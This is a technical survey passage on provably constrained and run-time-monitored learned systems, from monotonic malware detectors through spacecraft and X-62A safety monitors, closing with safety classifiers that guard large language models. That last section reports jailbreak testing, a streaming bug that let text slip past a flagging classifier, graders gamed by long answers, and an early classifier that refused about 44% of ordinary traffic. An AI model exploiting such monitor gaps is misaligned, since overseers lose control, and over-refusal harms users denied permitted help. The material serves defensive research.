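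Monotonicity also holds after rounding, unlike many properties proved over real numbers. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a rounded sum cannot fall when one of its terms rises. The program only has to add the terms in a fixed order and avoid overflow. Activation functions need more care. ReLU remains monotonic after rounding, but Manino and colleagues found that the rounded output of SoftSign can fall as its input rises.

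A monotonic filter can also stop as soon as the score passes the threshold, because no remaining feature can lower it. As with other early exits, this doesn't reduce the worst-case execution time. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies such models to logs of running programs, where later entries cannot cancel an alarm.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) used decision trees instead of a neural network in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. Their data came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and they labelled a file malicious if at least four products flagged it. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware with a false positive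 rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary classifier detected 74.6% with a false positive rate of 0.9%.

Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". However, the monotonic classifier also had only about half of the 200,000 features, because the researchers removed those that an attacker could easily change in either direction. The comparison does not show how much of the loss comes from the missing features and how much from the monotonic restriction. Some features also come from sandbox runs, so a purely static filter might perform differently.

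The guarantee covers only files that the classifier already detects, and it does not limit false alarms. One monotonic classifier, trained on scans up to March 2013, had a false positive rate of 1.0% on the scans that followed. On scans from February 2014 onwards, the rate was 9.1%, and detection had fallen from 57% to 49%. The ordinary classifier deteriorated similarly, so engineers have to retrain both.

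Incer and colleagues recovered most of the lost detection by running both classifiers and blocking a file if either flagged it. One such pair detected 73% of malware with about 1% false positives. The monotonic classifier alone detected 56%, and an attacker cannot hide those files by adding to them. An attacker might still hide the 17% that only the other classifier detected.

Fleshman and colleagues trained their networks on two million Windows files and tested them on 80,000. Non-negative weights lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4% for MalConv and from 95.5% to 91.1% for the six-byte model. Most of the loss was in detection, which fell from 97.2% to 88.8% for MalConv and from 98.7% to 88.5% for the six-byte model. With these weights, the attack on the six-byte model never succeeded, and only 0.6% of files still evaded MalConv.

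Microsoft reported in July 2019 that it had been using monotonic models in its Defender antivirus service since late 2018. The user's computer sends a description of a suspicious file to Microsoft's servers, which classify it in real time. The monotonic models detect less malware overall than the unrestricted ones, so Microsoft runs them alongside the unrestricted ones. Each month, one of its three monotonic models blocks malware that the others miss, on an average of 200,000 devices. This shows the model is useful in practice, but a count of devices can't be converted into a detection rate.

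Microsoft uses another learned model to combine the scores. If that model gives enough weight to the unrestricted scores, added content could still lower the final score. Incer and colleagues' rule avoids this problem because it blocks a file if either classifier flags it.

### When added content lowers a feature

In theory, no file should have got past the non-negative version of MalConv. Fleshman and colleagues traced the 0.6% of files that did to the way the network pads short files to a fixed length with a special value. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Added content, even random bytes, replaced some of the padding and lowered the score.

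One suggested fix is to make the padding contribute nothing to the score, but *Mal2GCN* (2021) identifies a more general problem. MalConv first looks up a list of numbers for each byte value. These numbers have no natural order, so replacing padding with another byte can raise some of them and lower others. The proof for non-negative weights still applies to the later layers, but adding content to the file does not necessarily raise their inputs.

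*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) defines robustness for whole programs. P ≤ P' means that an attacker can turn program P into P' using a stated set of changes. A detector is robust to those changes if no feature value decreases when P becomes P' and the classifier is monotonic.

They also prove a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitable features. The simplest construction uses the detector's own verdict as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. Because the detector is robust, no permitted change can lower this feature. Requiring monotonicity therefore rules out no robust detector if the features can be chosen freely, but the theorem doesn't help anyone find good features.

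Proportions are a common type of unsuitable feature. If 30 of 100 characters in a file are suspicious, the proportion is 30%. Adding 100 ordinary characters lowers it to 15%, while the count stays at 30. EMBER, a widely used feature set for Windows files, contains such proportions.

Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 detected malware files. With EMBER's features, at least one attack succeeded on 25% of files against ordinary boosted trees and on 26.5% against monotonic ones, so restricting the classifier alone did not help. With 40 features they chose because attackers cannot easily lower their values, the rates were 1% for ordinary trees and 0% for monotonic ones.

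The last percentage point came with a large drop in detection, which Gimenez and colleagues measured by the AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. With the 40 features, the AUC was 92.3% for ordinary trees and 76.2% for monotonic ones. The ordinary trees are clearly the better detector against these eight attacks, but only the monotonic ones have a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried.

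### The accuracy cost of monotonicity

Some of this loss in accuracy is unavoidable. If a harmless program has all the features of a malicious one, a monotonic filter must score it at least as high, so the filter cannot block the malicious program without also blocking the harmless one. Herzog and colleagues found that this applied to 32% of the malicious Android apps in their data when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 text strings. The share fell to 14% with 100,000 strings and to 3% with every string in the app. More detailed features can therefore greatly reduce the accuracy lost to monotonicity.

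The MalSets detector can use any string, including ones that first appear after training. A language model converts each string to numbers separately, and a small network turns these into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value found in any string. If two strings give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6), the result is (0.9, 0.6). Adding a third string can raise these maxima but never lower them, so only the final layer needs non-negative weights.

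Herzog and colleagues compared detectors on 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The table gives the F1 score over the last 30 months. This score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Detector | F1, unrestricted | F1, monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5% | 23.6% |
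| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network with a fixed list of strings | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% |

The strongest attack got at least 96% of previously detected malware past each unrestricted version and none past the monotonic ones. MalSets still loses a fifth of its F1 score, but it ends up scoring slightly higher than the unrestricted trees. All these F1 scores are low. MalSets's score of 38.4%, for example, means that if it detected 38.4% of malware, only 38.4% of its alarms would be correct.

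MalSets also needs far more computation than a linear model, which only adds one number per string. Its small network performs about 1.7 million multiply-adds per string, or 333 million for a typical app with 199 strings, excluding the language model. On the 100 MHz processor from the first section, that would take almost 7 seconds. A simpler text encoder might reduce the total. In the unrestricted version, three alternative encoders did at least as well, including one with no learned model.

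### Limiting how fast the score can change

Designers can also give a classifier a low Lipschitz bound L, the kind of limit on which the certifier in Murray's tests relied. It guarantees that

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L × ‖x − x'‖

for all inputs, where ‖x − x'‖ is the distance between them. If a file's score is above the threshold by a margin m, a change smaller than m/L cannot bring it down to the threshold.

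Each layer of a neural network has a norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change in its input. ReLU never stretches a change, so the product of the layers' norms is a valid L. Designers can keep L small by limiting each norm during training. For example, keeping every norm at or below 1 ensures that L is at most 1.

The product of the norms is often much larger than the true L, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as possible. Suppose the first layer doubles one input and halves another, and the second layer does the opposite. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product is 4. Together, the two layers leave every change the same size, so the true L is 1. For a margin of 2, the product guarantees safety only up to a change of 0.5, while the true limit is 2. With five such pairs of layers, the product is 1,024 and the true L is still 1.

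Even an exact L gives little protection against added content. Gimenez and colleagues point out that an altered image must still look right to a person, but nobody looks at a program's bytes, so an attacker can make changes of any size. If each feature can lower the score by at most 0.5, a margin of 4 protects against fewer than eight changed features, but an attacker can add hundreds. When Herzog and colleagues allowed up to 100 added pieces of code, SEC-SVM, an Android detector with a Lipschitz bound, missed all the malware it had previously detected. This did not contradict its guarantee, which covered only smaller changes.

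### Decision trees, alone and in ensembles

A decision tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves, and each leaf assigns one score to a box of inputs. A program can therefore check a property of a single tree by going through its leaves. To check monotonicity, it looks for a pair of leaves where the one with the higher score contains an input that is no larger in any feature than some input in the other. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, or 1,024 ordered pairs.

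An ensemble adds up the scores of many trees. Its running time is still easy to bound, since 1,000 trees of depth 5 need at most 5,000 comparisons. But its score depends on the combination of leaves that an input reaches. Ten trees of depth 5 have up to 32¹⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵. Many of these cannot occur because the leaves' boxes do not overlap, but finding the ones that can is hard in general. A tree with three comparisons can represent one clause of a 3-SAT problem, returning 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether the scores of n such trees can add up to n is therefore as hard as 3-SAT, as is verifying ReLU networks.

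Monotonic ensembles avoid this difficulty. If every tree is monotonic, so is their sum, so a program can check the trees one at a time. Incer and colleagues used a training program that makes every tree monotonic, so they could use 1,000 trees.

Other properties depend on how the trees interact. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) developed a training method for such properties and tested it on detecting web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency, spam accounts on Twitter, and links in spam tweets. Each classifier is a set of rules, one from each leaf of its trees. A solver searches for two inputs that violate a property. If it finds a pair, the training program adds a constraint that rules out the pair and adjusts the classifier. This repeats until the solver proves that no such pair exists, though the method can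 fail to find a classifier.

One of their properties, stability, limits how much the score can change when an attacker sets one feature to any value. The limit for spam accounts was 8, which is very loose. If confidence follows the usual logistic formula, a score of 3.9 corresponds to 98% confidence, and a drop of 8 would reduce that confidence to less than 2%. Chen and colleagues therefore added a property requiring that changing any one cheap feature cannot reverse a verdict made with at least 98% confidence.

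An ordinary classifier detected 87.0% of spam accounts with a false positive rate of 2.3%. One with all five properties that Chen and colleagues specified detected 81.6% with a rate of 2.4%. For cryptocurrency mining, an ordinary classifier and one with four properties both detected every malicious page in the test set, but the false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2% with the properties. Chen and colleagues call the effect on performance modest, but ten times as many false positives would be a serious problem for a filter that checks every page a user visits.

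The ensembles also had to be small, with 4 to 10 trees. Training typically took from 25 minutes to three days, compared with one minute for an ordinary ensemble. The advantage is that the proofs cover all inputs.

### Changes that the guarantee does not cover

An attacker can still evade a monotonic malware filter by removing features from the malware. Incer and colleagues assume that attackers cannot easily remove a function or file operation that the malware needs. This is plausible for ransomware, which has to read and write the user's files, but the proof does not show how hard removal would be.

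A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which unpacks itself when it runs, so static analysis may detect few of the original features. Fleshman and colleagues leave packed files to dynamic analysis. Incer and colleagues treat the use of any packer as a single suspicious feature, assuming that attackers who already use a packer have a reason to keep using one.

Digital signatures are one case where such assumptions can fail. Incer and colleagues treat the absence of a trusted company's signature as suspicious, because an attacker should not be able to obtain one. But Microsoft reports that several malware families carried trusted signatures, often because the attackers had impersonated real businesses. Incer and colleagues accept only well-known signers they have checked by hand, which would probably exclude most of these signatures. A signature stolen from one of the accepted companies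 would still lower the malware's score. Microsoft's monotonic models avoid this risk by ignoring signatures.

An attacker can also replace a system function with an equivalent one, which removes one feature and adds another. If the filter counts both functions together, the total stays the same. ERDALT, a second detector from Gimenez and colleagues, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It reached an AUC of 93.0%, and all eight attacks failed on 96% of the files. Its guarantee holds only if the training examples include every kind of change an attacker can make, so in practice it is not a formal guarantee.

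Herzog and colleagues note that monotonicity does not prevent an attacker from influencing the training data. If an attacker publishes many harmless apps with features typical of malware, training may reduce the weights of those features to almost zero. The detector would still be monotonic, but it would give the attacker's real malware a low score from the start.

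## A spacecraft controller checked while it runs

A monotonic malware filter gets its guarantee from a restriction on its weights. Engineers can rarely get a guarantee this way for a controller that steers a vehicle, because whether a command is safe depends on how the vehicle moves afterwards. With run-time assurance, they leave the controller unrestricted and check while it runs that a trusted backup could still take over in time.

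*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) tests such a check on a simulated satellite rendezvous. A chaser satellite approaches a target and must stay within a safe region that corresponds to its line of sight. Its state consists of three numbers for its position relative to the target and three for its relative velocity. Every 0.1 seconds, a controller sets the thrust along each axis.

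### A trusted backup and a rule for switching

The Simplex architecture is the classic pattern for run-time assurance. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. An untrusted controller normally steers the system, and a decision module applies the rule for switching between it and a simpler backup controller. Engineers verify the backup and the decision module in advance. *S3A* (2012) lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics among the earlier uses, and notes that engineers can safely upgrade the untrusted controller. They can therefore retrain a network in that role without repeating the proof, which they could not do with the ACAS Xu networks.

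The switching rule depends on which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as states from which the backup can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test based on this idea, in which the decision module checks whether the system would stay safe if the untrusted controller acted for one more interval and the backup then took over. If so, the untrusted controller continues. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in recoverable states, whatever the untrusted controller does.

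A craft that approaches its target in a straight line at speed v and can brake at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, if we ignore orbital motion. At 0.5 m/s and 0.01 m/s², that is 0.25/0.02 = 12.5 m.

A rule that switches at 12.5 m would be too late, because checking and switching take time. Suppose they take τ seconds, during which the learned controller may still accelerate at a. The distance needed is then

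vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

With τ = 2 s and a = 0.01 m/s², the craft travels 1.02 m and reaches 0.52 m/s before the brakes come on. It then needs another 13.52 m to stop, about 14.5 m in total.

| Delay | Distance needed at 0.5 m/s | Highest permitted speed at 14.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 12.6 m | 0.54 m/s |
| 2 s | 14.5 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 10 s | 23.5 m | 0.36 m/s |

A slower monitor therefore forces the craft to approach more slowly or to hand over to the backup further out. The delay in the formula must be an upper bound that includes the time between checks, the check's worst-case execution time and the thrusters' response time.

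Few real systems have such a simple formula for their recoverable states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) sorts the alternatives into three groups: algebraic conditions worked out in advance, fixed sets of safe states, and proofs computed on demand. Each trades computing time during operation against caution. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), for example, computes, while a vehicle is driving, where it could go over a short period. Henzinger and colleagues also compute proofs on demand, but use them to check a learned certificate.

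### A function that separates safe from unsafe states

The certificate is a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B is at least 0 in every starting state.
2. B is negative in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is at least 0, its rate of change plus α(B) is at least 0.

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. For example, if α(B) = 0.1B, B can fall by up to 1 per second when it is 10, but only 0.1 per second when it is 1. At B = 0 it cannot fall at all, so a system that starts with B at or above 0 can never reach the unsafe states, where B is negative.

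For the braking craft at distance d from its target, a suitable function is

B = d − v²/(2b),

the distance left over after an emergency stop. Under full braking, d shrinks by v metres per second and the stopping distance shrinks equally fast, so B stays constant and the third condition holds. If the craft accelerates at 0.01 m/s² instead, B falls by 2v per second, or 1 m per second at 0.5 m/s. The condition then fails at B = 0. The same function can thus be a valid certificate for one controller and an invalid one for another.

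For more complicated systems, engineers often train a neural network to serve as B, together with the controller. Training does not ensure that the network meets the three conditions, so this needs a separate proof. Henzinger and colleagues use a grid to illustrate how much computation it takes to prove this for all states. If a check needs 100 points along each dimension, six dimensions require 100⁶ points, or a trillion, while a single path through the same space needs only about 100. A satellite follows one path, so most of the computation in a full proof covers states the satellite will never visit.

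Henzinger and colleagues ran SEEV, a tool for verifying such certificates in advance, on four networks:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | valid | 50 s |
| 4 | 8 | valid | 253 s |
| 8 | 16 | none | over 2 hours |
| 16 | 16 | invalid | 6 s |

Rejecting the largest network was quick because a single counterexample is enough. SEEV did not finish checking the eight-layer network in two hours, even though that network has only about 2,000 parameters, less than a sixth as many as an ACAS Xu network.

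### Checking only the region ahead

At each step, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the satellite could reach within a chosen time, given its current state and the limits on its thrust. If this region contains no unsafe states, the satellite will stay safe for that time whatever the controller does.

If the two overlap, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B = 0. Because the certificate is a ReLU network, B is linear in each piece of the state space where no ReLU changes mode, so the monitor can check a piece with a set of linear inequalities. It starts with the piece containing that point, then checks the neighbouring pieces in which one ReLU has changed mode, and continues outwards within the reachable region. If any piece fails, the monitor raises a warning and can trigger a fail-safe or a backup controller. If all pass,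 the learned controller stays in control.

The lookahead has to allow for the monitor's delay. If the monitor observes the satellite every ε seconds and the fail-safe needs h seconds, the lookahead must be 2ε + h seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive verdict covers the next h seconds, provided that each check finishes within ε. The braking craft needs 50 seconds to stop from 0.5 m/s, so with ε = 0.1 s its monitor would need a lookahead of 50.2 seconds. The longest lookahead in the satellite tests was 20 seconds.

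The third condition, as Henzinger and colleagues write it, also depends on the thrust that the controller chooses, but their monitor has no access to the controller and uses the thrust limits instead. If the condition holds for every thrust within those limits, the controller cannot leave the certified region. If it holds only for some, a safe action exists, but the controller may not take it.

### Overhead and violations

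Henzinger and colleagues ran the monitor on 323 simulated approaches from random starting points. With the two certificates that SEEV had proved valid, it raised no warnings. With the other two, it raised more warnings the further it looked ahead:

| Lookahead | Runs with a warning, 8 layers | Runs with a warning, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 | 5 |
| 8 s | 26 | 31 |
| 12 s | 63 | 68 |
| 16 s | 113 | 124 |
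| 20 s | 164 | 181 |

The published counts for the eight-layer network contain an error. At 20 seconds, the 164 runs with a warning and the 142 without add up to 306 instead of 323. The warnings still show that the certificate was faulty, which SEEV had not established in two hours, so the monitor is also useful for testing certificates before a mission.

A warning means the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, so many of these runs might have ended safely. With the 16-layer certificate and a 20-second lookahead, the fail-safe would have interrupted 56% of the approaches. A shorter lookahead causes fewer interruptions but leaves the fail-safe less time to act.

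The average check took less than 16 ms in every test, well within the 100 ms control interval. But the proof requires every check to finish in time, which an average cannot establish. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer near the edge of the certified region, where the monitor has more pieces to examine. The monitor is therefore likely to be slowest when the satellite is closest to danger. They suggest running several checks in parallel if one interval is too short, but this also requires a limit on the time per check.

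### Monitors with fixed time and memory

Some properties are much cheaper to monitor because they involve only true-or-false observations and fixed periods of time. Engineers can write them in metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time windows to ordinary logic. For example:

- □[0,5] p means that p holds at every step from now until five steps from now.
- ◇[1,3] p means that p holds at some step between one and three steps from now.
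- p U[0,4] q means that q holds at some step within the next four, and p holds at every step before it.

The rule "if the craft is too fast, it must brake within three steps" becomes: fast → ◇[1,3] brake.

A fixed window limits how much the monitor must store. To check ◇[0,2] brake, the monitor adds an entry marked "maybe" at each step. If the brakes are on, it changes any "maybe" for the current step or the previous two to "true". If they are off, it changes the entry for two steps ago to "false", unless that entry is already "true". Suppose the brakes are on only in step 2 of steps 0 to 5. The property then holds for steps 0, 1 and 2, and the monitor reports at step 5 that the property failed for step 3. The monitor never needs more than three entries, however long the flight lasts. Without an upper limit on the window, an entry could remain "maybe" forever.

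*Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) presents a circuit that works this way, made of identical small units that each perform one logical operation and update a queue. Engineers can load a new formula through the input pins without changing the circuit, so a spacecraft could use one set of rules at long range and a stricter set near its target. Loading a formula into a small version took 41 clock cycles, and the monitor checked nothing during that time.

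The largest version handles 16 observations and windows of up to 256 steps. It would occupy 0.55 mm², about 0.14% of a typical processor, and produce one verdict per cycle at 1.25 GHz. These figures come from design software for a 32-nanometre process, and Hebballi and colleagues have not reported a manufactured chip. They also state that this version handles any formula with up to 16 operators, but some "until" operators (U) need three of its 16 units, so a formula with six of those would not fit.

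Even with a fast circuit, the monitor may have to wait 25.6 seconds to report a violation when the window is 256 steps long, because the satellite's control interval is 0.1 seconds. For switching, engineers need a property that fails while there is still time to act, such as "the distance is greater than the distance needed to stop". Other software has to calculate those distances before the circuit can use the result, and that calculation needs its own time limit.

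### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments, has flown with learned controllers under this kind of protection. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed machine-learning models. Test pilots on board can also disengage the AI agent, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

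According to Edwards Air Force Base, the programme that led to the first dogfights between an AI agent and a human pilot included 21 test flights. The developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. They could hardly have repeated a full conventional certification after each change. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in about 1.1 seconds. In a later campaign, an agent carried out 27 intercepts over eight flights using infrared sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*.

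The Edwards account concludes that the dogfights proved such AI can be used safely in aerospace, but they are weak evidence of how safe it is. Even if all 21 flights went without a mishap, they would show with 95% confidence only that the mishap rate is below about 13% per flight. The safety record also reflects the skill of the pilots on board, who would be absent from an unmanned aircraft.

A newer protection system for the X-62A avoids sudden switches. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. The system, Guardrails, supervised a human pilot in these tests, although its designers also intend it for AI agents. Its backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The computer repeatedly simulates this manoeuvre from the current state over a fixed period and records the smallest margin m to any limit. It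 then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βm).

If β is 0.01 per foot, the backup contributes 5% of the command at a margin of 300 feet, 61% at 50 feet and all of it at zero.

The turn serves the same purpose as the spacecraft's braking. Its radius is V²/(g tan φ) for speed V, gravitational acceleration g and bank angle φ. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km, so an aircraft flying straight at a boundary has to start turning at least that far away.

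The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. But in a test with a 4 g limit, the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails had capped the commanded load. In the mathematical model, the actual load can never exceed the command, but the real aircraft did not behave exactly like the model. The overshoot was harmless, though a guarantee for the real aircraft would need a margin for such differences.

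### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM has turned the Simplex pattern into a practice for aircraft, F3269. The first version, from 2017, covered only unmanned aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is still mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to parts of manned aircraft. It divides the protection into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. One of its worked examples covers a machine-learning autopilot, and another covers timing and latency.

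DO-178C relies on links from requirements to code, which neural networks lack. The practice offers a way around this problem by letting engineers leave the learned function outside the conventional process and verify the protective components around it instead. Engineers can also use car parts or software without source code in the untrusted function, and change that function later with little effect on the approval. The protective components must meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment. If their failure could be catastrophic, they must meet the strictest requirements, so the approach only helps if they are much simpler than the learned function.

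F3269 also allows a human to act as the recovery function, as the test pilots do on the X-62A. The practice does not cover hardware and software integration, and following it does not amount to regulatory approval. ASTM expects the practice to give authorities a way to accept functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods.

### When the backup, the sensors or the monitor fail

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the untrusted controller, so the guarantee is lost if the backup or the decision module fails. A single operating-system crash could stop all three programs. *S3A* describes a version that avoids this by moving the backup and the decision module to a separate FPGA.

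The backup can also be too weak even if it runs correctly. If a worn thruster brakes the craft at 0.008 m/s² instead of 0.01, the distance needed in the earlier example rises from 14.5 m to 17.9 m. Stopping may not be enough either, because a craft at rest beside its target in orbit usually starts to drift again, so the backup has to keep the craft safe for as long as the backup is in control.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance. The system checks the backup's behaviour during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In one case study, networks steered groups of simulated F-16s without collisions even though they occasionally issued unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that such schemes can work by letting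 the system return at any time to the last trajectory it found to be safe. Checking during operation moves work from the design stage into the control loop, where it has to meet the deadline.

Sensor errors are manageable if engineers know how large they can be. If the measured distance may be wrong by 1 m and the speed by 0.02 m/s, the craft must allow 16.6 m instead of 14.5 m to cover the worst case. Such a margin doesn't help if a camera system misses an object completely. Zheng and colleagues warn that reasoning can be formally correct but based on a wrong model of the world. The monitor and the controller often use the same sensors, so one error can mislead both. Predictions about others can also fail. The driving system in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* treats the other vehicle's speed and direction as constant for a short time, which is wrong if its driver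 brakes.

A learned monitor adds another component that engineers have to check. Suppose a controller issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 steps and a learned monitor misses 1% of dangerous commands. If the two fail independently, one dangerous command gets through per million steps. If both were trained on the same data and fail on the same unusual inputs, the rate could be as high as one in 10,000, the same as with no monitor.

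A neural certificate is also learned, but a conventional program can test it against exact conditions, as Henzinger and colleagues do. If the model of the satellite's motion is accurate and the check finishes on time, an error in training leads to warnings and unnecessary interruptions. A monitor that detects unusual camera images has no comparable conditions to test, so engineers can only measure its error rate on sample images, which is the same kind of evidence they already have for the controller.

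## Safety classifiers for large language models

A safety classifier for a large language model is a learned monitor that reads what a user asks and what the model answers, and stops the exchange if it classifies either as harmful. Like a monitor for unusual camera images, it has no exact conditions that engineers could test it against. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but some users get past that training with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model answer a question it would normally refuse.

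A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the user sees the text as it appears. The classifier should reach its verdict before the harmful part is on the screen. This deadline is usually soft, because the system can hold the text back until a late check finishes, and the user only waits slightly longer. If the system releases text without waiting, a late verdict cannot keep the user from seeing the harmful part. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test system in which a programming error could let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. At 50 tokens a second, that is about two and a half seconds of text. One tester seemed to have defeated the classifier completely, but the success depended on this error.

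Computation is a tighter limit than time for a safety classifier. Almost all exchanges are harmless, but the classifier has to check every one. If it needs a quarter as much computation as the model it guards, every answer takes a quarter more computation.

### Rules in plain English

Nobody has a formal specification of "harmful". Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic instead wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example requests and answers for each item, and the researchers added translated and reworded copies. They trained the classifiers on these examples. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and repeat the process.

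People can read the constitution, but the classifier learns only from examples based on it, so there is no proof that it follows the rules. The tests also relied on a language model, which compared each answer with a checklist of key facts to decide whether it gave away too much. Some testers scored well by producing very long answers or by changing the question into a harmless one, so a high score did not always mean that the answer was dangerous.

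The first design used two classifiers. One read the prompt, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer as soon as an estimate passed a threshold.

About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to defeat an early version of the classifiers. None reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in practice. An improved version blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The improved classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation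 by 23.7%.

The low refusal rate and the thousands of hours of testing therefore come from different versions of the classifiers. The refusal figure is also based on only about 19 additional refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, and found none. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary, reports that a bug bounty programme for the first generation found one.

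Neither classifier had access to the whole exchange, and some answers look harmless without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It uses about 50% more compute than the pair because a larger model processes the answers.

### Probes that read the model's activations

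A probe avoids most of this computation by reusing work that the guarded model has already done. For each token, every layer of the model computes thousands of intermediate values, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

A probe that reads every activation in a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs 188,416 multiply-adds per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 4 billion, or about 21,000 times as many. The probe can also run while the model is writing. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a separate classifier for answers always lags behind by at least one step of its own computation.

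A single odd token should not stop an answer, so the probe smooths its scores. One simple method averages the latest score with the previous average, starting from zero. If the threshold is 0.6 and the scores are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the averages are 0.05, 0.48 and 0.29, and the text passes. With scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the third average is 0.69, and the system stops the answer. The probe only has to store the latest average, however long the text becomes.

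Training the probe is difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph towards 50%, because half of its examples are labelled "harmful". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues weight the training penalty at each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the smoothed score before its conversion to a probability. If z is −4 in the harmless paragraph and 3 in the harmful part, the weights are about 0.1% and 99.9%, so the probe can rate the paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position, so training strongly discourages confident false alarms.

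The probe was tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to get dangerous information, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, slightly more than with a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

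### The cost of a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap check reads everything and calls an expensive one only when it finds something suspicious. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and the first passes on a fraction p, the expected cost is

c₁ + p·c₂.

In the first cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With the second classifier's compute set to c₂ = 1, the expected compute is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so reducing the second stage's compute would not have saved much more. They then replaced the first stage with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic. This lowers the expected compute to about 0.055, a reduction by a factor of 7.9, which is consistent with the factor of roughly 8 they report.

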